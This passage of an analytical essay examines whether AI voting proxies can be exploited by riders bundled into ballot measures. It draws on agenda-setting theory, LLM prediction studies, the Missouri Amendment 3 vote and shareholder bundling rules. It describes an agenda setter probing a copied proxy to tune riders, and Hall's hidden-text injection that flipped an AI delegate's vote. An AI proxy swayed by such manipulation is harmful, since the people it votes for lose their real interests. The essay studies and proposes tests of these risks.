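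Câmara and Eguia prove that, except in some trivial cases, an agenda setter who can divide policies this way leaves a majority no better off than under the status quo. If voters rank the policies in the same order, limiting the agenda setter to a single bill leaves every voter at least as well off as allowing more bills.

Splitting the bus measure gains the agenda setter nothing against Ana alone if she is informed. If the buses are offered in three parts worth 2 points each, each part can carry a rider that takes just under 2 points from her, so the riders still take just under 6 in total. Against the proxy that scores riders at zero, each part can carry a rider worth −8. Ana would gain 6 points from the buses and lose 24 from the riders, for a total of −18.

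An agenda setter has still more power when the legislature can keep amending a policy. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three rounds of voting and four policies, which the agenda setter ranks W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. The status quo is Z.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
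| 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

All three voters prefer Z to W, yet the agenda setter gets W by proposing Y, then X, then W. This works even though the voters can foresee the sequence. If they reject Y in the first round, the agenda setter can use the two remaining rounds to move from Z to Y and then to X. The first-round vote is therefore a choice between ending at W and ending at X, and voters 1 and 3 prefer W.

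Ali and colleagues show that, with enough rounds, the agenda setter gets their favorite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. Such alternatives always exist when the setter can add local spending or payments to a bill, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule. The setter can't do this with a ballot measure that voters decide only once.

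### What a copy of the proxy gives away

These models assume that the agenda setter knows what voters want. Real agenda setters have to rely on polls, past votes and guesswork. Jones and colleagues suggest that committee chairs already know a good deal about their members, but nobody knows a whole electorate that well.

AI proxies can supply some of it because software can be copied. If Ana's proxy is a public model with her profile added, the agenda setter can run the same model with an invented profile of a bus supporter and test hundreds of riders, or different wordings of one rider, before choosing what to put on the ballot. The copy shows how the proxy would vote but not what the land is worth to Ana, which the agenda setter doesn't need to know to get a rider past her proxy.

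An invented profile will probably work best for unaddressed provisions, since Ana's real profile doesn't mention them either. It will be less reliable if her proxy uses a detail the agenda setter can't see, such as her old vote for the library and the parking-lot sale.

If the agenda setter also obtained Ana's real profile, they could use even a very accurate proxy to learn roughly how large a loss she would accept. They could test land sales of increasing size and see that the proxy accepts one worth −5 and rejects one worth −7. The proxy would protect her from the −8 rider, but the agenda setter could then write one that took nearly all of her 6 points. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the agenda setter knew this limit. Asking Ana directly would be harder, because she might wonder why someone wanted to know.

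Winning a majority takes less information, because the agenda setter only has to predict the vote total. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* found that when fewer than 30 percent of citizens had been sampled, adding predictions from fine-tuned models estimated collective preferences more accurately than the sample alone. The predictions were more accurate for some citizens than others, so they don't provide the complete knowledge that Jones and colleagues assume, but they could be enough to estimate the vote total. The paper also warns that systems built to represent citizens could be used to monitor or influence them.

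The agenda setter can learn nothing from a copy of the proxy about the 60 voters who don't use one, and the copy may be out of date by the time of the vote. Ballot texts are often final weeks or months before the vote, and the model's maker could release a new version in that time. If the rider didn't work on the new version, all 26 mistaken votes would disappear at once, and support would drop from 61 back to 35.

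## Have AI proxies been tested against such packages?

No published experiment appears to have had AI voting proxies vote on packages with riders and compared the votes with what the principals wanted. A direct test would need people who had told the researchers, but not the proxy, what they thought of the rider. Some existing studies cover part of the problem by measuring how well language models predict people's choices, and others by measuring how easily a proposal's wording changes a model's vote. The closest study to a test with riders placed a serious flaw inside attractive business proposals.

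### Attractive proposals with one bad part

Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, simulated four company boards whose members all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The boards voted by majority on 154 short proposals written by a language model. All the proposals read persuasively, but some contained one fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations, contradictory figures, or unlimited authority for unsafe actions. Every board received the same AI-written analysis of each proposal. The boards differed only in a short description of their members' outlook, which included an attitude to AI for three of the four.

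| Members' attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% |
| None mentioned | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Skeptical | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The skeptical description stressed verification and human oversight. All the boards used GPT-4o, so the model was evidently able to catch most of the flaws, but whether it did depended heavily on a few sentences in the prompt. Opposition to handing decisions to AI agents, as some proposals did, explains little of the result, because the AI-skeptical board approved flawed proposals of that kind only 3.5 points less often than flawed proposals about ordinary operations.

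Ana's proxy might also do better if its instructions told it to check every clause. But the flaws used in the experiment were bad for any company, whereas a land sale can be lawful, well drafted and good for many voters. A careful proxy would notice the sale but still not know that it was worth −8 to Ana. The experiment also had no equivalent of the −4 rider, which Ana would accept to get the buses, so the skeptical board lost almost nothing by being careful.

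### Predicting views a person has not given

To judge the land sale, the proxy has to predict a view that Ana never expressed. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, studied a similar kind of prediction with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, picking the one they preferred each time. The 67 proposals came from the two main candidates' programs. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from descriptions of each person's age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

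The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70.4 percent. Guessing would have got half of them right. Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a party-based rule, which always predicted that left-wing people would choose proposals from Lula's program and conservatives would choose proposals from Bolsonaro's. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers chose proposals from Lula's program, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and every model was right at least 80 percent of the time. The models also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same program, where the rule makes no prediction.

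The models in this test, however, had no information about the choices of people in the second half, whereas Ana's proxy has many of her views and lacks one. Gudiño's dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reprints the study with the same models and accuracy figures, and describes it as a test of whether AI can predict citizens' preferences on proposals they have not evaluated. The accuracy figures, though, measure predictions about new people. Gudiño and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo fill in missing choices for people whose other choices it had seen, which is closer to Ana's case. This worked better, but they measured the improvement only by how well the predictions reproduced the preferences of the whole group.

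Choices between pairs also don't show how much a person likes or dislikes each measure, information a proxy needs. Ana would say she prefers the buses to the land sale whether the sale was worth +3 to her or −8, but the package would be worth +9 to her in the first case and −2 in the second. A model could therefore predict every such choice correctly without being able to identify the packages she would rather see fail.

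Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, did test predictions about the same people whose earlier choices the model had seen, although the choices were between lotteries. Each of 267 Americans made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Later they made 13 similar choices themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these later choices from different information:

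| What the model knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Most of the accuracy came from knowing what people in general choose, and the person's own data added at most nine points. Two earlier choices between lotteries where most people would agree raised accuracy only to 68 percent, while two harder choices were enough to match the accuracy reached with the written instructions. Ana's support for buses may be like one of the easy choices, because it reveals little about her if nearly everyone in her city wants better buses.

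The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A proxy that has never seen Ana make a choice involving public land has less relevant evidence, so its result for the land sale may be closer to the first row of the table than to the last. The percentages come from lotteries and probably wouldn't apply to ballots.

The participants were also poor judges of which agent was more accurate. Ellis and Huang asked them to choose between the agent with their instructions and the one with their past choices. Among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56 percent picked the more accurate agent, which is not distinguishable from chance. This is another reason to doubt Event Horizon's plan to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction.

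Shareholder voting could provide a more realistic test. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose that mutual funds let AI representatives vote for individual investors. They report no experiment, but suggest asking investors how they would vote on existing shareholder proposals and checking whether the models predict the answers. They also hope that representatives will eventually vote as an investor would after studying the proposal. That would make the test harder to score, because a vote that differs from the investor's could be a mistake or could be what the investor would have decided with more time. If Ana skimmed the ballot and voted for the package, but would have rejected it after studying it, a proxy that voted no would serve her better than one that matched her vote.

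### Why matching the group's decisions is not enough

The largest study of an AI voter, *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), compared it with groups rather than individuals. The agent, built on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, evaluated 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each one, it read the text, the forum discussion, the voting so far and the results of similar proposals, then picked the option it judged best for the organization's long-term growth. It chose the winning option 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter.

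Most of these votes were easy to predict, since the winning option had 94 percent of the voting power on average. Capponi and colleagues found that the agent's agreement with the outcome fell to 54.2 percent on the 156 proposals where the winner had at most 60 percent. Seeing the discussion and the running vote made little difference overall, since the agent still matched 91.7 percent of outcomes without them.

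Even perfect agreement with the outcomes would be weak evidence that a proxy represents an individual voter well. If 94 percent of voters support a proposal, a proxy that always predicts the majority's choice is right about the outcome but wrong about the other 6 percent of voters. Predicting the exact vote total isn't enough either, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters want the land sale, and the proxies vote yes for all 40 opponents and 20 of the supporters, and no for the other 40 supporters. The total would be correct, at 60 votes in favor, but 80 of the 100 proxies would have voted against their principals' wishes.

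Past outcomes have a further problem as a benchmark for riders, because they include any bad provisions that voters missed. If the members of a DAO approved a package because they overlooked a clause, an agent that overlooks the same clause gets credit for agreeing with them.

### Changing the vote by changing the text

The political scientist Andy Hall built something closer to a personal proxy, which he describes in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. Hall worked out a summary of his views on corporate governance and gave it to a delegate running on Claude Opus 4.5. He asked the delegate about a contentious shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. It recommended voting no, as he would have, and for the same reasons. When he added text to the proposal, hidden from human readers, that made false claims about who supported it, the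 delegate switched to yes. Hall says that advanced models often recognize such text as an attack, but not always.

Hall also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to follow the principles of the advisory firm ISS. The model agreed with ISS on more than 90 percent of 35 real proposals, although small changes to the instructions noticeably altered the rate. It was harder to sway than a model without the ISS instructions, but Hall got it to reverse its recommendation on a proposal for Disney to report on its diversity efforts by adding a visible section that presented the topic as a priority for large investors. He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal.

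These trials were informal, and Hall gives no success rate, so they show that an author can flip a proxy's vote but not how often. Unlike a rider, Hall's edits didn't change what the proposals required of the companies, so a proxy that looked only at those requirements would have ignored the edits. With a rider, the proxy fails if it ignores the change in requirements. The two failures could occur together, since whoever adds a land sale to a bus measure usually also writes the passage that explains it.

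Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, measured the effect of wording on a much larger scale. They gave 82 models from 11 families an imaginary vote in which everyone chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, and people who choose B survive if enough others do the same. One description stressed that A is safe for the person choosing it, and the other stressed that everybody survives if most people choose B. The rules were the same in both, except that the second description did not specify what happens if exactly half choose B. Each model answered each description 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first description and 68.8 percent with the second.

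The share choosing B rose in every family. It rose from 0 to 100 percent for Mistral's models but only from 25 to 35 percent for DeepSeek's, which could be chance. If ballot wording has similar effects, it could sway proxies from several companies at once. However, the models in this game had no principal and had to answer with a single letter. A proxy that knows its principal's views may be harder to sway, as Hall's ISS advisor was.

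Reasoning may also help. In an exploratory comparison by Wang and Zhang, the new wording raised the share choosing B by 76 points among models that answered directly and by 25 points among those that reasoned first. A later chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* also concludes that reasoning makes models more robust, in this case against hostile text aimed at systems that write consensus statements for a group.

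### Would newer models do better?

Newer models have superseded all the ones named so far. GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA-2, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are several generations old. Claude Opus 4.5 is more recent but is no longer Anthropic's leading model. Ellis and Huang got similar results when they repeated their analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which has also been replaced.

A newer model would probably catch more of the flaws in Mao and colleagues' proposals, since they were all in the text. It might also be harder to fool with Hall's edits. It seems less likely to be much better at predicting views a person has never given. The older LLaMA-2 did better than LLaMA-3 on the Brazilian choices. In the lottery experiment, a standard economic model with no language ability predicted 75 percent of people's later choices, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 with the same data. This suggests that the limit on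 accuracy came mostly from how little the earlier choices revealed, and perhaps from people's inconsistency.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could test proxies on riders directly. They would first ask several hundred people to rate, say, 60 possible provisions against the status quo, so that the ratings show both which provisions people prefer and how strongly they feel. They would give the proxy most of a person's ratings and withhold the rest. Each package would then combine a provision the person is known to support with one whose rating the proxy hasn't seen.

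For half the packages, the researchers would draw the rider at random from the hidden provisions. For the other half, someone playing the agenda setter would choose it. This player would have a copy of the proxy and earn a reward for passing certain unpopular provisions, but would not see anyone's hidden answers. Using those answers to pick the worst riders would exaggerate the danger, because real agenda setters rarely know so much.

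A few weeks later, each person would read a neutral explanation of every provision in a package and vote on the whole. The proxy would vote on the same package and have to answer yes or no, since whether it would stop and ask about the rider is a separate question.

This last vote, on the full package, is needed because adding up a person's earlier ratings assumes separable preferences. Someone might accept the sale of a parking lot only if better buses made parking less necessary, and adding two separate ratings would miss this. Comparing the vote with the sum would also show how often adding gives the wrong answer.

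A hypothetical example shows why the experiment needs both kinds of package. Suppose 15 percent of the random riders and 70 percent of the chosen ones are bad enough to turn the person against the package. Two proxies that ignore the rider would then score as follows.

| Proxy | Matches the person's vote, random riders | Matches the person's vote, chosen riders |
|---|---|---|
| Always votes yes | 85% | 30% |
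| Always votes no | 15% | 70% |

The proxy that scores every unaddressed provision at zero matches the pattern in the first row. A proxy that judged riders well would exceed 85 percent in the first column and 70 percent in the second, without information about how the rider got into the package.

The researchers would also need to measure how much of any success came from the principal's own answers. They could run the same model with no information about the person, as *From Delegates to Trustees* did when it asked a model whether each policy would benefit society as a whole. If the score barely changed, the proxy would mostly be voting according to the model's general views.

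People sometimes vote differently when they see the same package again, so the researchers should repeat some packages. If people cast the same vote both times on 90 percent of the repeated packages, even an ideal proxy could match only 90 to 95 percent of votes. The limit is 90 percent if people are completely undecided about a few packages and certain about the rest, and 95 percent if they waver slightly on all of them.

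Testing many different riders matters more than recruiting many people. Proxies that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so hundreds of wrong votes on one land-sale rider would mostly show how the model handles that rider.

A cheaper first version could use existing surveys, such as the American election study from which Jones and colleagues built their imaginary committees. Researchers would hide some of each respondent's answers and ask a proxy to vote on packages that include the hidden issues. But these respondents never voted on a package, so the researchers would have to work out the correct vote by adding up separate answers.

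## Do riders succeed with human voters and shareholders?

Human voters have an advantage over Ana's proxy because, once they notice a rider, they can ask themselves whether they like it. But they may not read far enough to notice it, and even if they do, an agenda setter can still attach anything that harms them less than the favored measure benefits them. A package recently failed in a Missouri vote, though one result is weak evidence of how bundling affected the outcome.

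### Missouri's Amendment 3

In 2024 Missouri voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution by a certified vote of 51.6 to 48.4 percent (Ballotpedia, *Missouri Right to Reproductive Freedom Amendment (2024)*). The next spring the Republican-led legislature voted to put a repeal on the November 3, 2026, ballot. According to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 3, Prohibit Abortion and Gender Transition Procedures for Minors Amendment*, the new text would have banned abortion except in cases of medical emergency, fetal anomaly, rape or incest, with a 12-week limit for rape and incest. It would also have banned gender-transition surgery, cross-sex hormones and puberty blockers for minors. The League of Women Voters reports that an appeals court allowed both bans to be put to voters as one question.

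Although most of the text concerned abortion, the abortion ban was closer to being the rider because it was the less popular part. KJZZ's *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* (2026) quotes the state auditor, Republican Scott Fitzpatrick, who thought abortion was close to a 50/50 issue in Missouri and transgender treatment "probably more like an 80/20 issue." This was a politician's estimate, but Saint Louis University's *SLU/YouGov Poll* (2026) of 900 likely voters had found a similar difference in February. At least 67 percent opposed allowing minors to receive each kind of treatment, while voters split 47 to 43 in favor of legal abortion in the first 12 weeks.

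The campaign for the amendment focused on the more popular part. Its yard signs and television ads stressed transgender treatment, as KCUR's *Transgender care takes center stage in Missouri Amendment 3 campaign* (2026) reports, and one speaker told a room of Republicans that talking about that part could get the measure passed. Opponents called that part "ballot candy." The campaign answered that the two bans belonged together because both protected children.

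The legislature had already passed most of the treatment ban in 2023. KBIA's *Missourians reject Amendment 3, keeping abortion legal in the state* explains that the ban on surgery is permanent, while the bans on puberty blockers and hormones expire in August 2027. Voters who wanted minors to have no access to such treatment would therefore have gained less from the amendment than its signs suggested. They were in the same position as Ana when existing law already pays for some of her buses. The amendment would still have kept the drug bans from expiring and made all the bans harder to undo. A spokesman for the opponents told KCUR that the treatment would remain banned however people voted. That was true of surgery, but the drugs would remain banned after August 2027 only if lawmakers renewed the ban.

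The opponents also had far more money. KSMU's *Final pitch over Missouri abortion ban turns to fight over voter power* (2026) reports that by late October they had raised more than $27 million, much of it from large out-of-state donors, while the supporters had raised a little over $7 million. About 55.5 percent of voters rejected the amendment. The Board of State Canvassers announced the official results on December 4, according to the Missouri Secretary of State's *Election Night Results*.

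### What the defeat leaves open

The simplest way to estimate the effect of bundling is to compare the two elections. In 2024, 48.4 percent of voters opposed the abortion right, and in 2026 only about 44.5 percent voted for the package that would have repealed it. By this comparison, adding the popular provision reduced support for the abortion ban by almost 4 points.

But much else changed between the two votes. The earlier one was in a presidential election and the later one in a midterm, and KCUR's *Missouri's support for abortion rights only grew since last vote* (2026) found that turnout fell least in Democratic strongholds. KCUR's *Missouri workers group has big ballot plans* (2026) notes that voters in the midterm also rejected nearly every other Republican priority on the ballot, so the package might have lost votes for reasons unrelated to its contents. The new abortion ban also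 had exceptions for rape and incest, which Missouri's old ban lacked, and supporters hoped these would attract moderates.

A survey of people who voted is more informative because it asked about the two parts separately. The advocacy group LGB Courage Coalition quotes the results from the health policy organization KFF in *Missouri Voters Protected Abortion, Not Pediatric Gender Medicine* (2026). In the survey, 58 percent opposed repealing the abortion right and 62 percent supported the treatment ban. If everyone had voted on the repeal alone in line with these answers, it would have received at most 42 percent. The package received about 44.5 percent, so bundling may have added 2 or 3 points to the abortion ban's support.

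That estimate is uncertain. Sampling error alone could erase a gap of 2 or 3 points, and people answered after a long campaign that tied the two issues together. The survey also can't show who stayed home, or who turned out only because transgender treatment was on the ballot. Still, it suggests that any gain from bundling was small, and that bundling may have defeated a treatment ban that would have passed alone. Colorado voters approved a ban on transgender surgery for minors the same day, with 51.9 percent by the coalition's count. The coalition, whose co-director had campaigned for Amendment 3, now wants Missouri's legislature to take up the treatment ban separately.

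The same survey found many people who, like Ana, supported one part of the package but disliked the other more, and so voted against the whole. According to KFF Health News' *Midterm Voters Split on Abortion and Trans Healthcare Ballot Questions*, 40 percent of those who voted no, or about 22 percent of all voters, supported restrictions on transgender treatment but opposed repealing abortion rights.

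It is less clear how much each part mattered to the others. KFF Health News reports that among people who voted no, 59 percent said abortion was more important to their vote and 33 percent said the two issues were equally important. *Missouri Poll* (New, 2026) concludes that the treatment provision did little to sway voters. But in February, Saint Louis University had found that views on transgender treatment predicted support for the amendment better than views on abortion did, after accounting for party, age, education and income. Both findings could be right, since the first records the reasons people gave after the election and the second is a correlation from nine months earlier, before most of the campaign. Neither shows how anyone would have voted on the abortion ban alone.

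In February the amendment led by 47 to 40 percent. The pollsters later revised its support to 50 percent, and by August it had dropped to 43 percent, with 44 percent opposed (Spoerre, 2026, *Latest Missouri poll finds another razor thin margin ahead of November vote*). The February pollsters had shown respondents the full ballot language, including the repeal, so most early supporters had at least seen it, and the drop is hard to explain by people finding out about the abortion ban later. The campaign may have changed how much the repeal mattered to them, or undecided voters may have settled on no, as they often do with ballot measures.

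Another Missouri package did pass, in November 2024, with about 68 percent of the vote. It banned ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, and barred noncitizens from voting, which Missouri law already did. The result doesn't show that the ban needed the noncitizen provision to pass, since voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected ranked-choice voting the same day in measures without such a provision.

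### Experiments that vary the package

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding at random what each person's package contains. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) did this in *Combining Climate, Economic, and Social Policy Builds Public Support for Climate Action in the US*. Their survey used a conjoint experiment, in which Americans judged climate packages whose parts varied at random. The researchers could therefore compare support for packages with and without a job guarantee, for example, and attribute the difference to the guarantee.

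They found that adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee raised support for the climate package. An agenda setter with an unpopular provision therefore has good reason to pair it with a popular one. In *Policy Packaging Can Make Food System Transformation Feasible*, Fesenfeld, Wicki and colleagues (2020) similarly concluded from surveys in China, Germany and the United States that the right combination of policies could make costly measures against meat consumption acceptable to the public.

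These experiments also indicate that popular parts of a package raise support and unpopular parts lower it, so a less popular rider loses the agenda setter more votes. This limit on riders disappears when a proxy scores every unaddressed provision at zero. But respondents in a conjoint experiment see every part of the package in a short list. A land sale on page 40 of a bus measure might lower support much less, because fewer people would read that far. Respondents also didn't hear from an organized opposition, which can turn people against a provision they had barely considered.

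An average effect can also hide the people harmed. If a job guarantee raises support by 5 points, 5 percent of people may have switched to yes, or 15 percent may have switched to yes and 10 percent to no.

A similar experiment could have measured the effect of bundling in Missouri by asking one random group about the abortion ban alone, a second about the treatment ban alone and a third about both together. Each group would have needed about 4,400 people, nearly five times as many as the whole February poll, to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups by the usual statistical standard.

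### Packages put to shareholders

Shareholders also vote on packages, and most already vote through someone else. Few attend the annual meeting. Most instead fill in a proxy card, a form that authorizes people chosen by the company's board to cast their votes. The board usually sets the agenda too, by deciding which proposals go on the card.

Bebchuk and Kamar (2010), in *Bundling and Entrenchment*, showed that companies could get a staggered board by combining it with a merger. On a staggered board, only some of the directors, usually a third, face election each year, so someone trying to take over the company must win two elections, about a year apart, to gain a majority of the seats. Shareholders had become unwilling to approve staggered boards when asked directly. But if they approved the merger, they would end up owning shares in a company whose charter included a staggered board.

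Suppose the merger adds $10 to the value of a share and the staggered board takes away $3. A shareholder who understands both will vote yes and gain $7, though she would have gained $10 without the staggered board. Similarly, Ana would accept a rider worth −4 to her to get the buses.

Bundling is fairly common outside mergers as well. *Quieting the Shareholders' Voice* (Cox, Ferri and colleagues, 2016) examined more than 1,300 management proposals, using four definitions of improper bundling because people disagree about when two changes count as separate. The share of proposals that counted as bundled ranged from 6.2 percent under the strictest definition to 28.8 percent under the broadest. Some of those bundles were surely harmless, and a bundled proposal's success wouldn't show that it needed the bundling to pass, because shareholders approve most of what management proposes.

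### The separate-vote rule

In the United States, Rule 14a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) restricts bundled measures by requiring the proxy card to list each separate matter and let shareholders approve it, reject it or abstain.

In the best-known case under the rule, Apple asked its shareholders in 2013 for a single vote on several changes to its charter. One would have required directors to win a majority of votes in uncontested elections. Another would have taken away the board's power to issue preferred stock without shareholder approval. Greenlight Capital, a hedge fund that owned Apple shares, supported the first change but opposed the second because it wanted Apple to issue preferred stock. Greenlight sued, and in *Greenlight Capital v. Apple* a federal judge in New York blocked the vote. Apple then withdrew the proposal.

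It's unclear whether most shareholders shared Greenlight's objection. The pension fund CalPERS, another large shareholder, supported Apple's whole proposal. The judge didn't have to decide who was right about preferred stock, because the rule entitled shareholders to vote on it separately either way. A rule like this can protect voters without anyone working out what the rider is worth to them.

The rule has gaps. The SEC's staff said in 2014 that companies may combine matters that are "inextricably intertwined," and that the staff would not ordinarily object if a company attached immaterial changes to a material one. Cox and colleagues thought this guidance had weakened the rule. In 2015 the staff said that shareholders on both sides of a merger should get a separate vote on a material charter change, such as a staggered board, if the change would have needed shareholder approval on its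 own. But the companies may still make the merger conditional on approval of that change.

A condition like that takes away most of the benefit for an informed voter. Suppose Ana's ballot has separate questions on the buses and the land sale, but neither takes effect unless both pass. If the sale is worth −4 to her, she has to vote for it to get the buses, as she would with a single question. Her proxy might still benefit, because it can't answer the second question from her view of the buses and has to recognize that it has no information about her view of the land sale. It would lose that benefit if it worked out that the two questions depend on each other and scored them together at +6.

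ISS, one of the two advisory firms that JPMorgan dropped, tells investors in its American voting guidelines to judge bundled or conditional proposals case by case, weighing the benefits and costs of the package and voting against it if the combined effect is bad for shareholders. This method suits shareholders better than citizens. Most shareholders want their shares to gain value, so an adviser can estimate the effect of a staggered board once for all of them. But an adviser can't expect a general estimate of what public land is worth to voters to fit Ana. Cox and colleagues also found that the advisory firms had no well-defined way of discouraging bundles.

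### When a shareholder says nothing

Individual investors in the United States vote only about 30 percent of the shares they own, so companies and exchanges have had to decide what a representative may do with the rest.

| What the shareholder did | What happens to the vote on that item |
|---|---|
| Marked a choice on the card | The representatives vote as marked |
| Signed the card but left the item blank | The representatives may vote, usually as the board recommends, if the card said in bold type how they would |
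| Gave her broker no instructions on a routine item | The broker may vote |
| Gave her broker no instructions on any other item | Nobody votes |

Leaving an item blank is therefore risky for a shareholder who dislikes what the board recommends, though Rule 14a-4 requires the company to tell her in advance how her representatives will vote on it. The rule also limits their votes on business that isn't on the card. They may use their own discretion on matters that reached the company too late to be included, or on how to run the meeting, but the company can't leave off something it plans to raise and then vote her shares on it.

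The last two rows of the table come from Rule 452 of the New York Stock Exchange, which covers brokers who hold shares for their customers. A broker who has received no voting instructions from a customer by the tenth day before the meeting may vote the shares, but only on routine items, such as approving the company's auditor. Mergers and contested matters aren't routine. The exchange stopped treating director elections as routine in 2010, and many governance changes backed by management in 2012.

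Under this rule, the exchange decides whether a subject matters enough to need the customer's instructions, and the broker doesn't try to guess what she wants. If the same rule covered Ana's proxy, the proxy could not vote on a land sale without hearing from her, however strong its evidence that she liked the buses.

The 2012 change that gave shareholders this protection also made it harder for companies to pass reforms that most shareholders wanted, including the removal of staggered boards. Some charter amendments need a majority, or even two-thirds, of all shares in existence, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against.

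### What Missouri's voters had and a silent proxy lacks

Twenty-two percent of Missouri voters supported restrictions on transgender treatment but opposed the repeal. If they had all used AI proxies that had information on their view of treatment but not their view of abortion, and those proxies had scored the repeal at zero, the proxies would have voted yes and the package would have passed with about two-thirds of the vote. Yes votes from about a quarter of this group would have been enough to change the result.

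Real proxies would probably do better on this particular package, because most people have said something about abortion somewhere. The land sale is a more typical rider, in that people are less likely to have said anything about it. But Missouri's voters also had help that Ana's proxy lacks. They had almost 18 months between the legislature's decision and the election, and a well-funded opposition spent much of that time telling them what else was in the amendment. KSMU reports that on one Saturday in October, more than 600 volunteers knocked on 14,000 doors, urging people to vote against it and another measure. The ballot title also helped. An earlier version had opened with a guarantee of medical care for emergencies and miscarriages, but the final one, in the Missouri Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Measures*, opened with the repeal of the abortion right, so even a voter who read only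 the first line would have seen the repeal, which the yard signs left out.

Greenlight had enough money at stake in Apple to read the proposal closely and hire lawyers. A rider that harms thousands of people slightly may have no such opponent, and a tired voter at the end of a long ballot can miss it as easily as a proxy can. People are therefore probably best at catching conspicuous riders on subjects they already care about, and worst at catching obscure ones.

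A proxy could read the campaign material itself, as Event Horizon's agents read the forum debate, and it might read far more of it than Ana would. It could learn from an opponent's leaflet that the land includes a park, or that the buyer is a friend of the councilor. But a campaign also gets people to form opinions they didn't have before. Ana might see a photograph of the park and realize that she would hate to lose it. Her proxy can read the same leaflet, but unless someone asks her, it has to guess how she would react.

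Ana could see the leaflet herself and tell her proxy to vote no, as some principals would. But people who delegate their votes to avoid reading ballots are unlikely to read many leaflets about them. As more voters delegate, a rider's opponents have fewer people to persuade and less reason to pay for a campaign, so people who still vote themselves also get less warning.

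## How well do single-subject rules keep riders off the ballot?

A single-subject rule requires a bill or ballot measure to deal with only one subject. If a court applied such a rule to Ana's ballot and decided that buses and public land were separate subjects, her proxy would never have to vote on the package. But the court could decide that both provisions concern public transport and let the package through. American courts have argued for more than 150 years about how broad a subject can be, and their decisions are still hard to predict.

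### Where the rule came from

*Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (Marshfield, 2026) recounts the usual history of these rules, which begins in ancient Rome. Roman lawmakers passed unpopular laws by joining them to popular ones until 98 BC, when Rome prohibited laws that combined unrelated provisions. In colonial America, assemblies took measures that officials in London would have rejected and hid them in acts those officials would accept. In 1702 Queen Anne told Lord Cornbury of New Jersey to stop mixing unrelated matters in one act. New Jersey closely followed her wording when it put a single-subject rule in its constitution in 1844, and 38 states had such a rule for their legislatures by 1900.

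Marshfield, a law professor, read the records of 63 debates about the single-subject rule at state constitutional conventions to learn why Americans took it up in the 1840s after more than a century of little interest. He found that the delegates were mostly worried about special legislation, meaning laws that applied only to one person, company or town. Such a law might grant a couple a divorce, charter a corporation or give money to a town. By one estimate, these laws made up about 90 percent of those Indiana passed in 1849 and 1850. Each helped a few people at everyone else's expense, so legislators had good reason to trade votes for them.

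Georgia responded even earlier to a rider much like Ana's. Its 1798 constitution barred laws from containing anything different from what their titles stated, because speculators had got a land grant through the legislature without anyone noticing.

In 1912 Ohio became the first state to apply the single-subject rule to citizens' initiatives. Courts now usually say they enforce the rule on initiatives to spare voters from confusing measures and to stop provisions that would fail alone from passing with the help of others.

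### Where it applies and who enforces it

Ballotpedia's *Single-subject rule for ballot initiatives* counts 26 states where citizens can put some kind of measure on the statewide ballot, 16 of which have a single-subject rule for such measures. Marshfield counts 18 states with the rule out of 24. He counts only states where citizens can propose laws or constitutional amendments themselves, and his 18 include Massachusetts, which requires the parts of an initiative to be related.

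Single-subject rules are short, and California's constitution provides only that an initiative with more than one subject may not go to voters or have any effect. Several states also allow "matters properly connected" with the subject. According to Marshfield, only Nevada defines a single subject, and its definition merely repeats the test judges already use, whether the parts are "functionally related and germane to each other."

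At least six states have a separate-vote requirement for constitutional amendments, whether proposed by the legislature or by citizens. Ballotpedia describes it as a ban on amendments that change more than one article or section of the constitution. An amendment that created a state bus fund and relaxed the limits on selling public land might have one subject, public transport, but it would make two separate changes to the constitution. Montana's Supreme Court held in 1999 that the state's separate-vote requirement was stricter than the single-subject rule. The court pointed out that an initiative to "improve Montana's government" could rewrite nearly the whole constitution and still have one subject.

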